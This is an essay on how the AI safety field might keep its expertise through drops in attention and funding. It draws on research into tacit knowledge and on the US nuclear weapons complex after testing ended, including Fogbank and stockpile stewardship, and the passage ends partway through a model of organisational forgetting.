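# Preserving AI safety expertise through swings in public and funder attention

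## What a research field knows and how it can lose it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes technical research, the evaluation of AI models, and policy. The field is young and has grown during a surge, a period of fast-rising attention or money. Surges end, and those in nuclear weapons research and pandemic preparedness were followed by lean periods, years in which attention, money or both stayed well below their peak. In a lean period, a field can lose people and some of its knowledge with them. How serious that loss is depends partly on what kind of knowledge the field has.

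### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that one person can write down and another can use without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by doing the work, or by working beside someone who does it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets matter because knowledge that nobody could write down is a much bigger problem than knowledge that nobody has written down yet.

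The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who started *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". *An Example of the Good Life*, in the London Review of Books, gives the stock example of people who can ride a bicycle but cannot write instructions that would let a non-cyclist get on and ride away. Polanyi also had a political reason to like the idea. He feared state planning of science, as Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, and if scientific skill was personal, then only working scientists could manage science. It therefore helps that the best-known evidence came from someone else, who observed laboratories directly.

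Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed British physicists trying to copy a new laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser (transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser) early in 1970. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked his list by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He found no laboratory he had missed. Success was easy to judge, since a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

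Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging people. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, someone moved temporarily. Two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one also failed.

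In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained many of the failures. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one has too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current). Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built a frame too. Physicists who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to fire.

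The physicists with working lasers often did not know which details mattered either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Yet lasers worked at another British laboratory, which had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and at an American one, which had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

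Some of what looks like tacit knowledge here was secrecy. The universities were competing, and one scientist admitted to always telling the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins also said that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well, and he did not rule out that someone might one day build the laser from published work alone. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to build from it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances.

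A second case shows how long this kind of knowledge can take to pass between laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a measurement that physicists at Moscow State University had been reporting for about twenty years. They used an electric field to make sapphire crystals vibrate and timed how slowly the vibration died away, which is expressed as a quality factor, or Q. Moscow reported values up to 4 × 10⁸, but until the summer of 1999 no laboratory elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but they still didn't get a high reading. They got one in June 1999, during his second visit. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

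The Glasgow physicists learned techniques from their visitor, such as hanging the crystal from a much shorter thread and doing the trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which saved over an hour each time. They also learned patience. They had been inclined to accept an answer when several runs in a morning agreed, but their visitor would go on for days, making tiny changes, before he believed a number.

Collins sorted the knowledge that passes between people in this way into five kinds. Concealed knowledge is what an expert keeps back or a journal has no room to print. Mismatched salience means that the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner does not know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge is easy to show but hard to put into words or pictures. Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters but that neither person has noticed. "Uncognizable" knowledge is an ability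 that people use without knowing how, such as forming sentences in their own language. Only uncognizable knowledge might stay unwritten for good, and Collins noted that philosophers disagree even about that. Most of the rest can become ordinary knowledge when someone works out what matters or builds it into a machine.

Machines can reduce a field's dependence on individual skill. In molecular biology, Dennis recounts, each laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands" to run PCR, the reaction used to copy DNA. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine and train people to use it.

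People can also rediscover what they lack. Carrigan reports that Iran's engineers lost a significant number of uranium centrifuges before they discovered that technicians were assembling them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that were enough to unbalance a rotor at 60,000 revolutions a minute. Fabric gloves solved the problem, which probably set them back by weeks. Dennis similarly concludes that nuclear weapons programmes without tacit knowledge fail more often early on, cost more and finish later, but do not usually stop. This evidence suggests that losing tacit knowledge mainly delays a field, and that the harm depends on how soon the field needs the knowledge again.

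### How expertise goes missing

A research field loses knowledge most visibly when people leave. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) had left by August 2024. At least four senior people quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Someone who leaves a company may continue the same work elsewhere, so the field can lose less than the employer does, but the team still loses a person its newer members could have learned from.

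A field can also keep its experts but train nobody to replace them. The damage takes years to show because of the training lag, the time between deciding to train people and having them ready to work. Dennis puts this lag at roughly ten years for an excellent astrophysicist learning to design nuclear weapons in the United States.

A field can also lose knowledge when its experts are still employed but stop practicing their expertise. A Nature editorial mentions security analysts who believe that the end of nuclear testing is eroding the tacit knowledge behind the bomb, a process they call the bomb's "uninvention".

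Finally, records and equipment disappear. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund attached to a cryptocurrency exchange, closed when the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022. Its website and grant database went offline, and only copies remain. Even skilled people need records. The Glasgow physicists once spent three weeks failing to get a high reading from a crystal that their Moscow colleague had left them. He then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that it was not as good as he had told them.

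### Three kinds of support

When people say that interest in a field has collapsed, they may mean a fall in public attention (what the news covers and ordinary people worry about), government priority (what officials assign staff and budgets to), or funding from foundations, individual donors and companies. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, a five-stage account of how interest in a problem rises and fades, describes public attention. Government priority and funding need not follow the same cycle. The Manhattan Project, for example, had almost unlimited government support while the public knew nothing about it.

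Funding for AI safety came before wide public attention or government action. Worldwide spending was already about $9 million in 2017, and in 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy alone gave about $73 million. Wide public attention came only after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The FTX Future Fund, by then probably the field's second-largest donor, shut down the same month. For a few months, public interest rose steeply while the fund's grantees wondered whether they would have to return their grants. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024.

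### AI safety in late 2026

80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* lists the main lines of work: technical research, governance and policy, security, and fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and placing people). Technical research includes alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and tends to do).

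People with AI safety expertise work at companies, nonprofits, universities and government bodies. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research. University research groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, both government bodies, are large employers by the field's standards.

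AI safety has no census, but the fullest count, from September 2025, puts the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, compared with about 400 in 2022. The count was made by listing every organisation that web searches and an AI research tool could find, then estimating each one's staff from its website. This gave about 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations that do policy, advocacy and similar work. The count leaves out researchers who do safety work at places that don't advertise it, and it misses many Chinese groups. It also includes some people at broad research centres who work on other questions.

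The company figures are the least reliable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, puts the number at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with only 25 in the 2025 count. Part of that gap may be growth, but most of it probably reflects different definitions of a safety worker. Replacing the older company numbers with Olson's figure would raise the total to nearly 1,400. A fair guess for late 2026 is between 1,000 and 2,000, and anyone who gives a more exact figure should say whom it includes.

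Research fellowships were expecting 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more people than the 2025 count found in the whole field. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programmes that take career-changers, most of which require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Employers struggle to find experienced managers and senior researchers who can supervise the newcomers. This shortage makes tacit knowledge harder to pass on, because newcomers learn it by working alongside experienced people.

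Money for AI safety comes from philanthropists, AI companies and governments. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn mainly pays for, is a good deal smaller, and the Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals. AI companies pay for their own safety teams. Governments pay for the institutes and for some university research, sometimes alongside philanthropists. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million for a US National Science Foundation safety programme in 2023 and 2024. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and they hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Much of the current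 and expected money depends on what AI companies are worth.

### What is in dispute

People who have studied other fields disagree about how much of this expertise would survive a lean period and what could be done beforehand to keep more of it. Some hold that expertise needs practice, so the skill is lost when the work stops, however good the archive. Others think that people can record most of it or rebuild it later, as Iran's engineers did with the gloves, if they accept the delay. A more hopeful view is that a surge of attention leaves behind laws, institutes and trained staff that last after the public has moved on. Some researchers blame boom and bust itself, because a field that hires quickly and then cuts has trained people for jobs that no longer exist, and the next cohort of students notices.

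Funders can spend now, while good people are available, or build a reserve in good years to pay for work in lean ones. A reserve looks sensible to funders who expect AI safety to need steady work for decades, but those who expect the dangerous years to come before the lean ones think the money would be spent too late to help.

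## The view that expertise dies when practice stops

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in a qualified sense. In their account, the physics will survive in textbooks, but weapons design also rests on judgement that younger designers pick up from older ones. If design work stops and nobody trains a new generation, that judgement dies with the people who had it. A state could still make the weapons again, but it would have to reinvent much of the work rather than copy it. This partly contradicts the common assumption that states could rearm after dismantling every warhead because the knowledge would remain.

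MacKenzie reprinted the article with light edits in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The argument starts from the claim that skills decay without practice. When the last skilled person dies, no complete set of instructions exists to copy, so relearning the skill may take as long as learning it did the first time. The new practitioners also can't be certain they have recovered the same skill. Modern archaeologists, for example, have taught themselves to chip flint tools, but they have only limited ways to check whether their methods match those of Stone Age people. For nuclear weapons, the two sociologists suggested that a gap of about two generations might be long enough for the tacit knowledge to vanish.

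### The wartime laboratory

When the United States set up the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943, physicists already understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough for one of them to explain it to the first recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought producing the nuclear material was the only hard part and designing the weapon would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, estimated in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site had room for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries.

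Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos, but most came from practical jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple. The laboratory had to build up a large engineering division. It also hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. On one problem, the theorists' work had become too formal to be much use, and they got most of their physical intuition from talking with Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British physicist with long experience in that field.

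So published physics was plainly not enough to build a bomb, but it is less clear that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that Los Alamos might mainly have needed explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering. They thought the historical record suggested otherwise, but noted that few historians had examined it with this question in mind.

### How designers learn judgement

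Their second body of evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and its rival, Livermore. By the late 1980s designers worked with computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they did not think these programs contained most of what a designer needs to know. One of them said the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physics at best and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25 percent of it. Designers had to judge which parts of a program to trust, and several of them described this as an art.

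A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful, roughly half the ten-year training lag. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not, because "it's too dynamic." Younger designers instead took their results to senior colleagues who had been through many tests, and no design went into production without long review by other designers. One designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their ideas.

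Very few people had this judgement. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that there were at most a few dozen and that the number was falling fast.

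The factories depended on judgement too. Written specifications never covered everything, and production workers learned to fill the gaps. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the plant sent a report to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether it mattered. Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

The interviewees had a motive to stress their own importance. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and a good argument against a ban was that designers would lose their skill without tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to exaggerate what their programs could do. This is a fair reply, but most of the designers had worked only on advanced weapons with little margin for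 error, so their accounts may overstate how much judgement a simpler weapon requires.

### Countries that began with someone else's design

Written knowledge does not seem to be enough to copy a working design quickly. The Soviet Union had the best chance to do this. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of the American atomic bomb. The Soviet team decided that copying it was safer than relying on its own design. Yuli Khariton, who led the team, asked for 70 people. Officials asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The work took four years, slightly longer than the American project, even though Stalin gave it enormous priority. Khariton later said that his scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments again.

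Britain had people as well as information, since more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war, some of them compiled a manual from memory. The first plans for a British research establishment assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Britain took five years to build the device it tested in 1952, which differed from the one it had meant to copy. The scientists knew what the finished product should be like, but often did not know how to make it. Some of the delay came from other parts of the British state being slow to release skilled staff, rather than from a lack of knowledge.

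China had Soviet advisers for a few years, but the weapons designers among them shared so little that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". China's programme took about nine years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master part of it. Iraq spent heavily on foreign equipment from the mid-1970s but still had no weapon by 1991. Inspectors found a shortage of skilled staff, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also ended Iraq's first plan for obtaining material.

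Even within the United States, documents were not enough to transfer weapon design skill from one laboratory to another. When Livermore opened in 1952, its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the laboratories were bad. Livermore's first two tests failed, one of them so badly that the tower holding the device was still standing afterward. The government began to trust Livermore's designs only around 1956. Ambition also contributed to the early failures, because Livermore had deliberately tried ideas that Los Alamos had not.

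As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could tell in 1995, however, every other country's first nuclear test had worked. If local, personal skill were essential in the strongest sense, some of those tests should have failed. Most outside experts think North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely did fail, but it is one case against several. The record better fits a weaker claim, that a newcomer can acquire the skill without teachers but needs years and a large organisation to do it. Nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken, because these countries were also producing their own nuclear material during those years.

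### After testing stopped

In 1992 Congress voted to halt nuclear testing, and Los Alamos carried out the last test before the halt on 23 September. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), a Sandia National Laboratories paper by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, reports that a test could take several years to prepare and cost tens of millions of dollars. It needed hundreds of people, from designers and radiochemists to drillers and crane operators, and no single person understood the whole job. Newcomers learned by working on tests and gradually taking on more responsibility. The halt therefore removed the laboratories' main method of training people as well as their final check on a design.

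Los Alamos cut its workforce from about 15,600 to under 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. It hired about 115 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996, while more than 400 left. The hiring figures come from the Chiles Commission, which Congress set up to study how to maintain US nuclear weapons expertise. At the end of the decade, the commission criticised the Department of Energy for having no comprehensive plan to manage knowledge or replace its experts.

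By then money had returned through a programme of computing and laboratory experiments called stockpile stewardship, but the unease remained. One senior engineer worried that younger colleagues might not be able to carry out a test if asked. A senior designer pointed out that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only had nuclear tests. He wanted to know who would certify the next generation of experts.

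The anthropologist was more optimistic than the people she studied. Nearly fifteen years after the halt, *TRUTH is Generated HERE* called the weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Many of the most experienced people had gone, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of American weapons. This is good evidence that the laboratories kept the trust of the government and the military, but weaker evidence that they kept their skill, because an outsider has almost no way to tell whether a designer's judgement has got worse.

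*Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), a student paper by an Air Force officer, said that the last scientists with experience of designing and testing weapons were by then preparing to retire. Buffett judged that neither the working environment at Livermore nor its data system did much to pass on tacit knowledge. He also claimed that the government had not recognised the problem, but the Chiles Commission's work and the archives that both laboratories started in the early 1990s suggest that it had.

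A designer who started at 27 and had completed ten years of training by the last test would be 71 in 2026. Someone who joined just in time to watch that test would be about 60. Almost everyone who trained fully under the old system has therefore reached retirement age, though some may still advise their successors.

Official reviews show continuing concern but don't establish how large the skills gap is. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, a major review in 2022 called for a plan to revitalise the laboratories' scientific facilities and workforce. GAO has since recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the laboratories and weapons factories, analyse that workforce. This recommendation suggests that NNSA does not fully know what skills it has, but it does not show that the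 shortage is large. The loss of people in the 1990s is much better documented than its effect today.

### Fogbank

A clearer case of lost skill involves a classified material, code-named Fogbank, used in some American warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, then stopped production and dismantled most of the facility. In 2000 NNSA decided to make it again to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

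NNSA identified Fogbank early as one of the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan. It would build a new facility by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process, and meanwhile practise on a small surviving pilot plant. It would also consider an easier substitute.

Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years opened about a year late after a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and only partly resumed. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet NNSA had warned in its review of an earlier warhead programme that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often a wrong assumption.

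In March 2007 the final batches had problems. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, delaying the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems and $23 million developing a substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept a warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its idle technicians in practice. The total was roughly 1 to 3 percent of the W76 programme's cost, depending on which of NNSA's changing estimates is used, and excluded the cost of building the new facility.

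NNSA had reconstructed the process from historical records. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, drawing on a Los Alamos journal, reports that the new product was purer than the old one. The trouble arose because the impurity turned out to be necessary. If the original workers never knew that it mattered, this was what Collins called unrecognised knowledge, and better records would not necessarily have preserved it. The agency recertified the process in 2008, eight years after deciding to restart production.

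In answers in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied forgetting the recipe and described normal difficulties in starting a complex process. It admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, but said the new material was as good as the original, if not better.

Some critics of NNSA also play down the loss. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads the audit as proof of bad management and sees no sign in it that expertise was missing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that NNSA only needed to put some emphasis on production. Both groups had reason to be sceptical because supporters of a new warhead design were using Fogbank to argue that the country could no longer maintain its old warheads. Claims about lost expertise in this field nearly always help somebody's case. MacKenzie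 and Spinardi hoped that such losses might make disarmament easier to sustain, while other opponents of new weapons preferred to say that little had been lost.

NNSA needed those two years to relearn the skill because its experienced people had gone. Poor management then used up half of that time. The auditors blamed management, and the year's delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the year's delay in the programme. A better-run programme might have recovered the skill without missing its deadline, but it would still have had to pay for the recovery.

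Fogbank may not be the last case of this kind. According to The War Zone, a GAO director told Congress in 2020 that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993.

### Plutonium pits

The restart of pit production is far larger. Pits are the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, and the United States made them in quantity at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado until 1989. NNSA now plans to make 80 a year, with 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, according to GAO's *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate* (2023).

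The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal year 2024, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer because the information was classified. Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec* that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" production. The administration's goal of 80 pits a year by 2030 looks doubtful. According to *GAO* (2026), a notice from the campaign group SRS Watch about a federal audit, Savannah River is supposed to supply most of those pits, but its plant will not operate until 2035.

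Nobody can give a reliable total cost for pit production. The Energy Communities Alliance's *ECA Update* repeats GAO's judgement that it is probably NNSA's largest investment in weapons production infrastructure so far. As of April 2026, GAO was still waiting for a life-cycle cost estimate that met its standards. GAO had also asked in 2020 for a single master schedule covering all plutonium work, and Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that NNSA had not produced one by December 2025. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) puts the combined cost of NNSA's 28 major construction projects, not all of which are for pits, at more than $30 billion.

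The effort to restart plutonium pit production is weaker evidence than Fogbank for the view that skill dies without practice. Most of the documented trouble concerns buildings, designs and budgets, and NNSA's construction projects run late even when they have nothing to do with plutonium. Workers surely had to relearn things after Rocky Flats closed, but the audits do not separate that from the other problems. The pit effort does show how expensive it can be to restart work after the facilities have gone too, since even a country that had kept all its plutonium workers would still need facilities.

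### Slower and less certain

MacKenzie and Spinardi never claimed that the ability to build nuclear weapons would disappear for good. MacKenzie gives three reasons for caution. Everybody now knows that the weapons work, which would encourage people to persist through early failures. Related industries, above all nuclear power, keep some of the same skills alive. A state might also settle for a cruder weapon than past programmes aimed at, which would require less expertise. Ritchie (2023) is sympathetic to the idea of unmaking weapons programmes, but also accepts in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a determined state could probably rebuild one if it ignored time, difficulty and cost.

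The American case does not fully test the argument. The United States stopped explosive testing, but it kept its laboratories, continued hiring and paid people to work on its existing weapons. The pause in testing is also still well short of two generations. Like Dennis's evidence, the American evidence so far points to delay and extra cost, but no permanent loss of ability.

A delay matters less when people have something they can use while they wait. The Navy got through the Fogbank delay by replacing ageing parts in the warheads it already had. AI safety researchers would have less to use in the meantime, since new models appear every few months and test results for an old model may not apply to its successor.

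The other loss is confidence. The United States also stopped testing for three years from 1958, and staff at the weapons laboratories came to rely more on their computer programs. Towards the end of the pause, some senior people left. One veteran remembered that everyone began to believe the calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how much ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on many of the weapons at once.

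Growing certainty may be the first sign that people's judgement is fading. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 of its leading current and retired staff to discuss its future, and several of them feared this would happen again. One said there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially their own designs. The same speaker suggested that, without tests, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and nobody in the published discussion disagreed.

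## The view that expertise can be recorded or rebuilt

To keep that ability, the government retained its weapons designers and paid for stockpile stewardship as a substitute for the tests. The programme is the main evidence for a more hopeful view, that a field loses only part of its expertise in a lean period and can rebuild what it loses. In the strongest version of this view, people write down what they can and keep practising on related problems. If they still lose something, capable newcomers can work it out again because they have the literature and know that the job can be done.

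### Replacing the tests

Stewardship began as a bargain. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes a two-day meeting that went badly for the directors of the weapons laboratories. On the second afternoon, one of them said that the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without testing if they got the same resources they had had for testing. The programme's budget started at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion.

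A nuclear test showed at once whether a whole device worked. Stewardship, which the Department of Energy formally adopted in 1995, divides that question into smaller ones that scientists can answer without a nuclear explosion. McNamara (2002), in *Representing Time*, describes the main parts. Staff examine components from stored weapons for signs of ageing. They run small experiments, including subcritical ones, in which the nuclear material never sustains a chain reaction. They also simulate the weapons on computers and use archived data from old tests. The laboratories also recorded interviews with designers close to retirement, to save some of the reasoning missing from the files. Once a year, experts from the laboratories, the department and the military certify that the weapons would work.

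Much of the money paid for machines. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, the world's most powerful laser, and Los Alamos got a facility for studying how weapons implode. In 2024 the laser produced a record 5.2 megajoules of fusion energy, which NNSA said would help its scientists explore the physics behind the stockpile. Livermore also installed El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Hoagland, a senior NNSA official, told a Senate committee in 2025 that El Capitan was running full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons.

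These are real achievements, and some of them go beyond what the laboratories could do when they were still testing. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) presents them as proof of an "extraordinary reservoir of technical talent", but the agency has a motive to say so because it is asking Congress for money. Better evidence comes from specialists with less to gain, who agreed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. They evidently thought that the United States still knew more than its rivals after 33 years without a test.

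### What insiders say is missing

McNamara, who also wrote *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, found that the designers had become assessors, who judged whether a defect in an old weapon mattered. One member of a design group told her, "We're not designers anymore and some people around here don't like that idea." The senior designer who worried about certifying the next generation called the annual certification "a paper exercise".

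The laboratories had built their confidence by trying new designs and seeing whether their predictions held, not by firing the same design enough times to get good statistics. Each new design tested the designers as well as the device. Simulating an old weapon gives a designer fewer chances to be plainly wrong. The Department of Energy expected trouble from the start, and wrote in a 1997 planning document that the skills unique to nuclear weapons "will atrophy".

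The anthropologist Joseph Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, said part of the original idea was to put both bombs and their makers' knowledge into "a deep freeze at 1992 levels", ready to thaw in an emergency. This could not work because both the people and the weapons kept ageing. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005) described a Los Alamos weapons designer as a rarity. The last new weapon had entered the arsenal in 1987.

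The laboratories also suffered from bad management despite their funding. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) reports Hugh Gusterson's judgement that morale at Los Alamos was the worst in its history, and he blamed policy decisions and managers. NNSA has also planned more thoroughly for facilities than for staff. Its internal science plan of July 2024 set out 46 investments in facilities over 20 years but did not include the full workforce analysis that GAO wants, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). Officials told GAO that they had concentrated on facilities because of a deadline.

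### Knowledge that people remake

In the uninvention argument, older designers hold tacit knowledge that they must pass on before they retire. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, objected in 2007 that people remake tacit knowledge in their exchanges with one another, so it is not a fixed stock that dwindles. On his account, when a young physicist and a veteran argue about a simulation, they produce partly new knowledge suited to their current work, rather than a degraded copy of the veteran's judgement.

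The problem of ageing weapons supports Sims's view. During the Cold War, the laboratories expected a weapon to last 15 to 20 years and replaced weapons often enough to keep the average age below 15, so designers had little reason to learn how a much older weapon would behave. Their successors have to predict this, so even a perfect record of what designers knew in 1992 would have left them with much to learn.

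But the skill that people remake may not be the one they lost. A group that assesses old weapons will get better at assessing them but may still be unable to design a new one. People can also talk each other into a mistake, as people at the laboratories did during the testing pause that began in 1958. Sims's argument works best for a group that stays together, has hard problems to solve, and can find out when it is wrong. If a lean period breaks up the group, its members lose the exchanges through which they could remake the skill.

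### How far newcomers got from the open literature

In May 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists who were new to nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, because nobody knew how many countries might eventually build a bomb. It expected the work to take a year. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts the total effort at three person-years over about two and a half years. A Livermore weapons designer later told the physicists that their device would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

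This is strong evidence that three able people can recover the basics of a secret subject without a teacher. They had some advantages over the wartime scientists, since they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published physics.

They were also unusually good, in the top quarter of new American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded. They had some help from experts, too. When they wanted an experiment or certain calculations done, they sent a written request, and senior laboratory staff stood in for the support teams that a real country would have had. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the project showed scientific know-how was not the limiting factor. This overstates the result, because the staff's replies supplied some of the know-how.

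The rules made the work harder in other ways. Livermore allowed only written contact, so that nobody could give away an answer with a facial expression. The physicists therefore never had to defend their ideas in front of knowledgeable colleagues, which Frank called a "vital feedback process". They put off some questions and dropped others because they did not want to look foolish.

Their mistake about timing may be the most useful result for other fields, because people who are relearning a subject can't easily tell how much they still lack. Late in 1965 they thought they needed another month or two, but they took about a year. They didn't realise that the next calculations would bring them to a completely new level of understanding, and they later admitted that they would have handed in the earlier design if they had known how long the work would take.

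The experiment also produced only a paper design, which nobody built or tested. The production plant would have needed several hundred staff. The physicists saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon without testing, and modern arsenals consist largely of these far more powerful weapons. In 2010, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute asked experts whether a workforce with no experience could quickly rebuild existing American designs. Some replied that it "might scarcely be possible at all", according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

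### Measuring how fast organisations forget

Factories offer better numbers than laboratories because they make the same thing many times. As workers gain experience, each unit usually takes less labour. Economists can then check whether the labour needed rises again after a slowdown, which would suggest that the organisation has forgotten something. The usual model has two parts:

K(t+1) = λK(t) + q(t)

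unit cost is proportional to K(t)^(−b)

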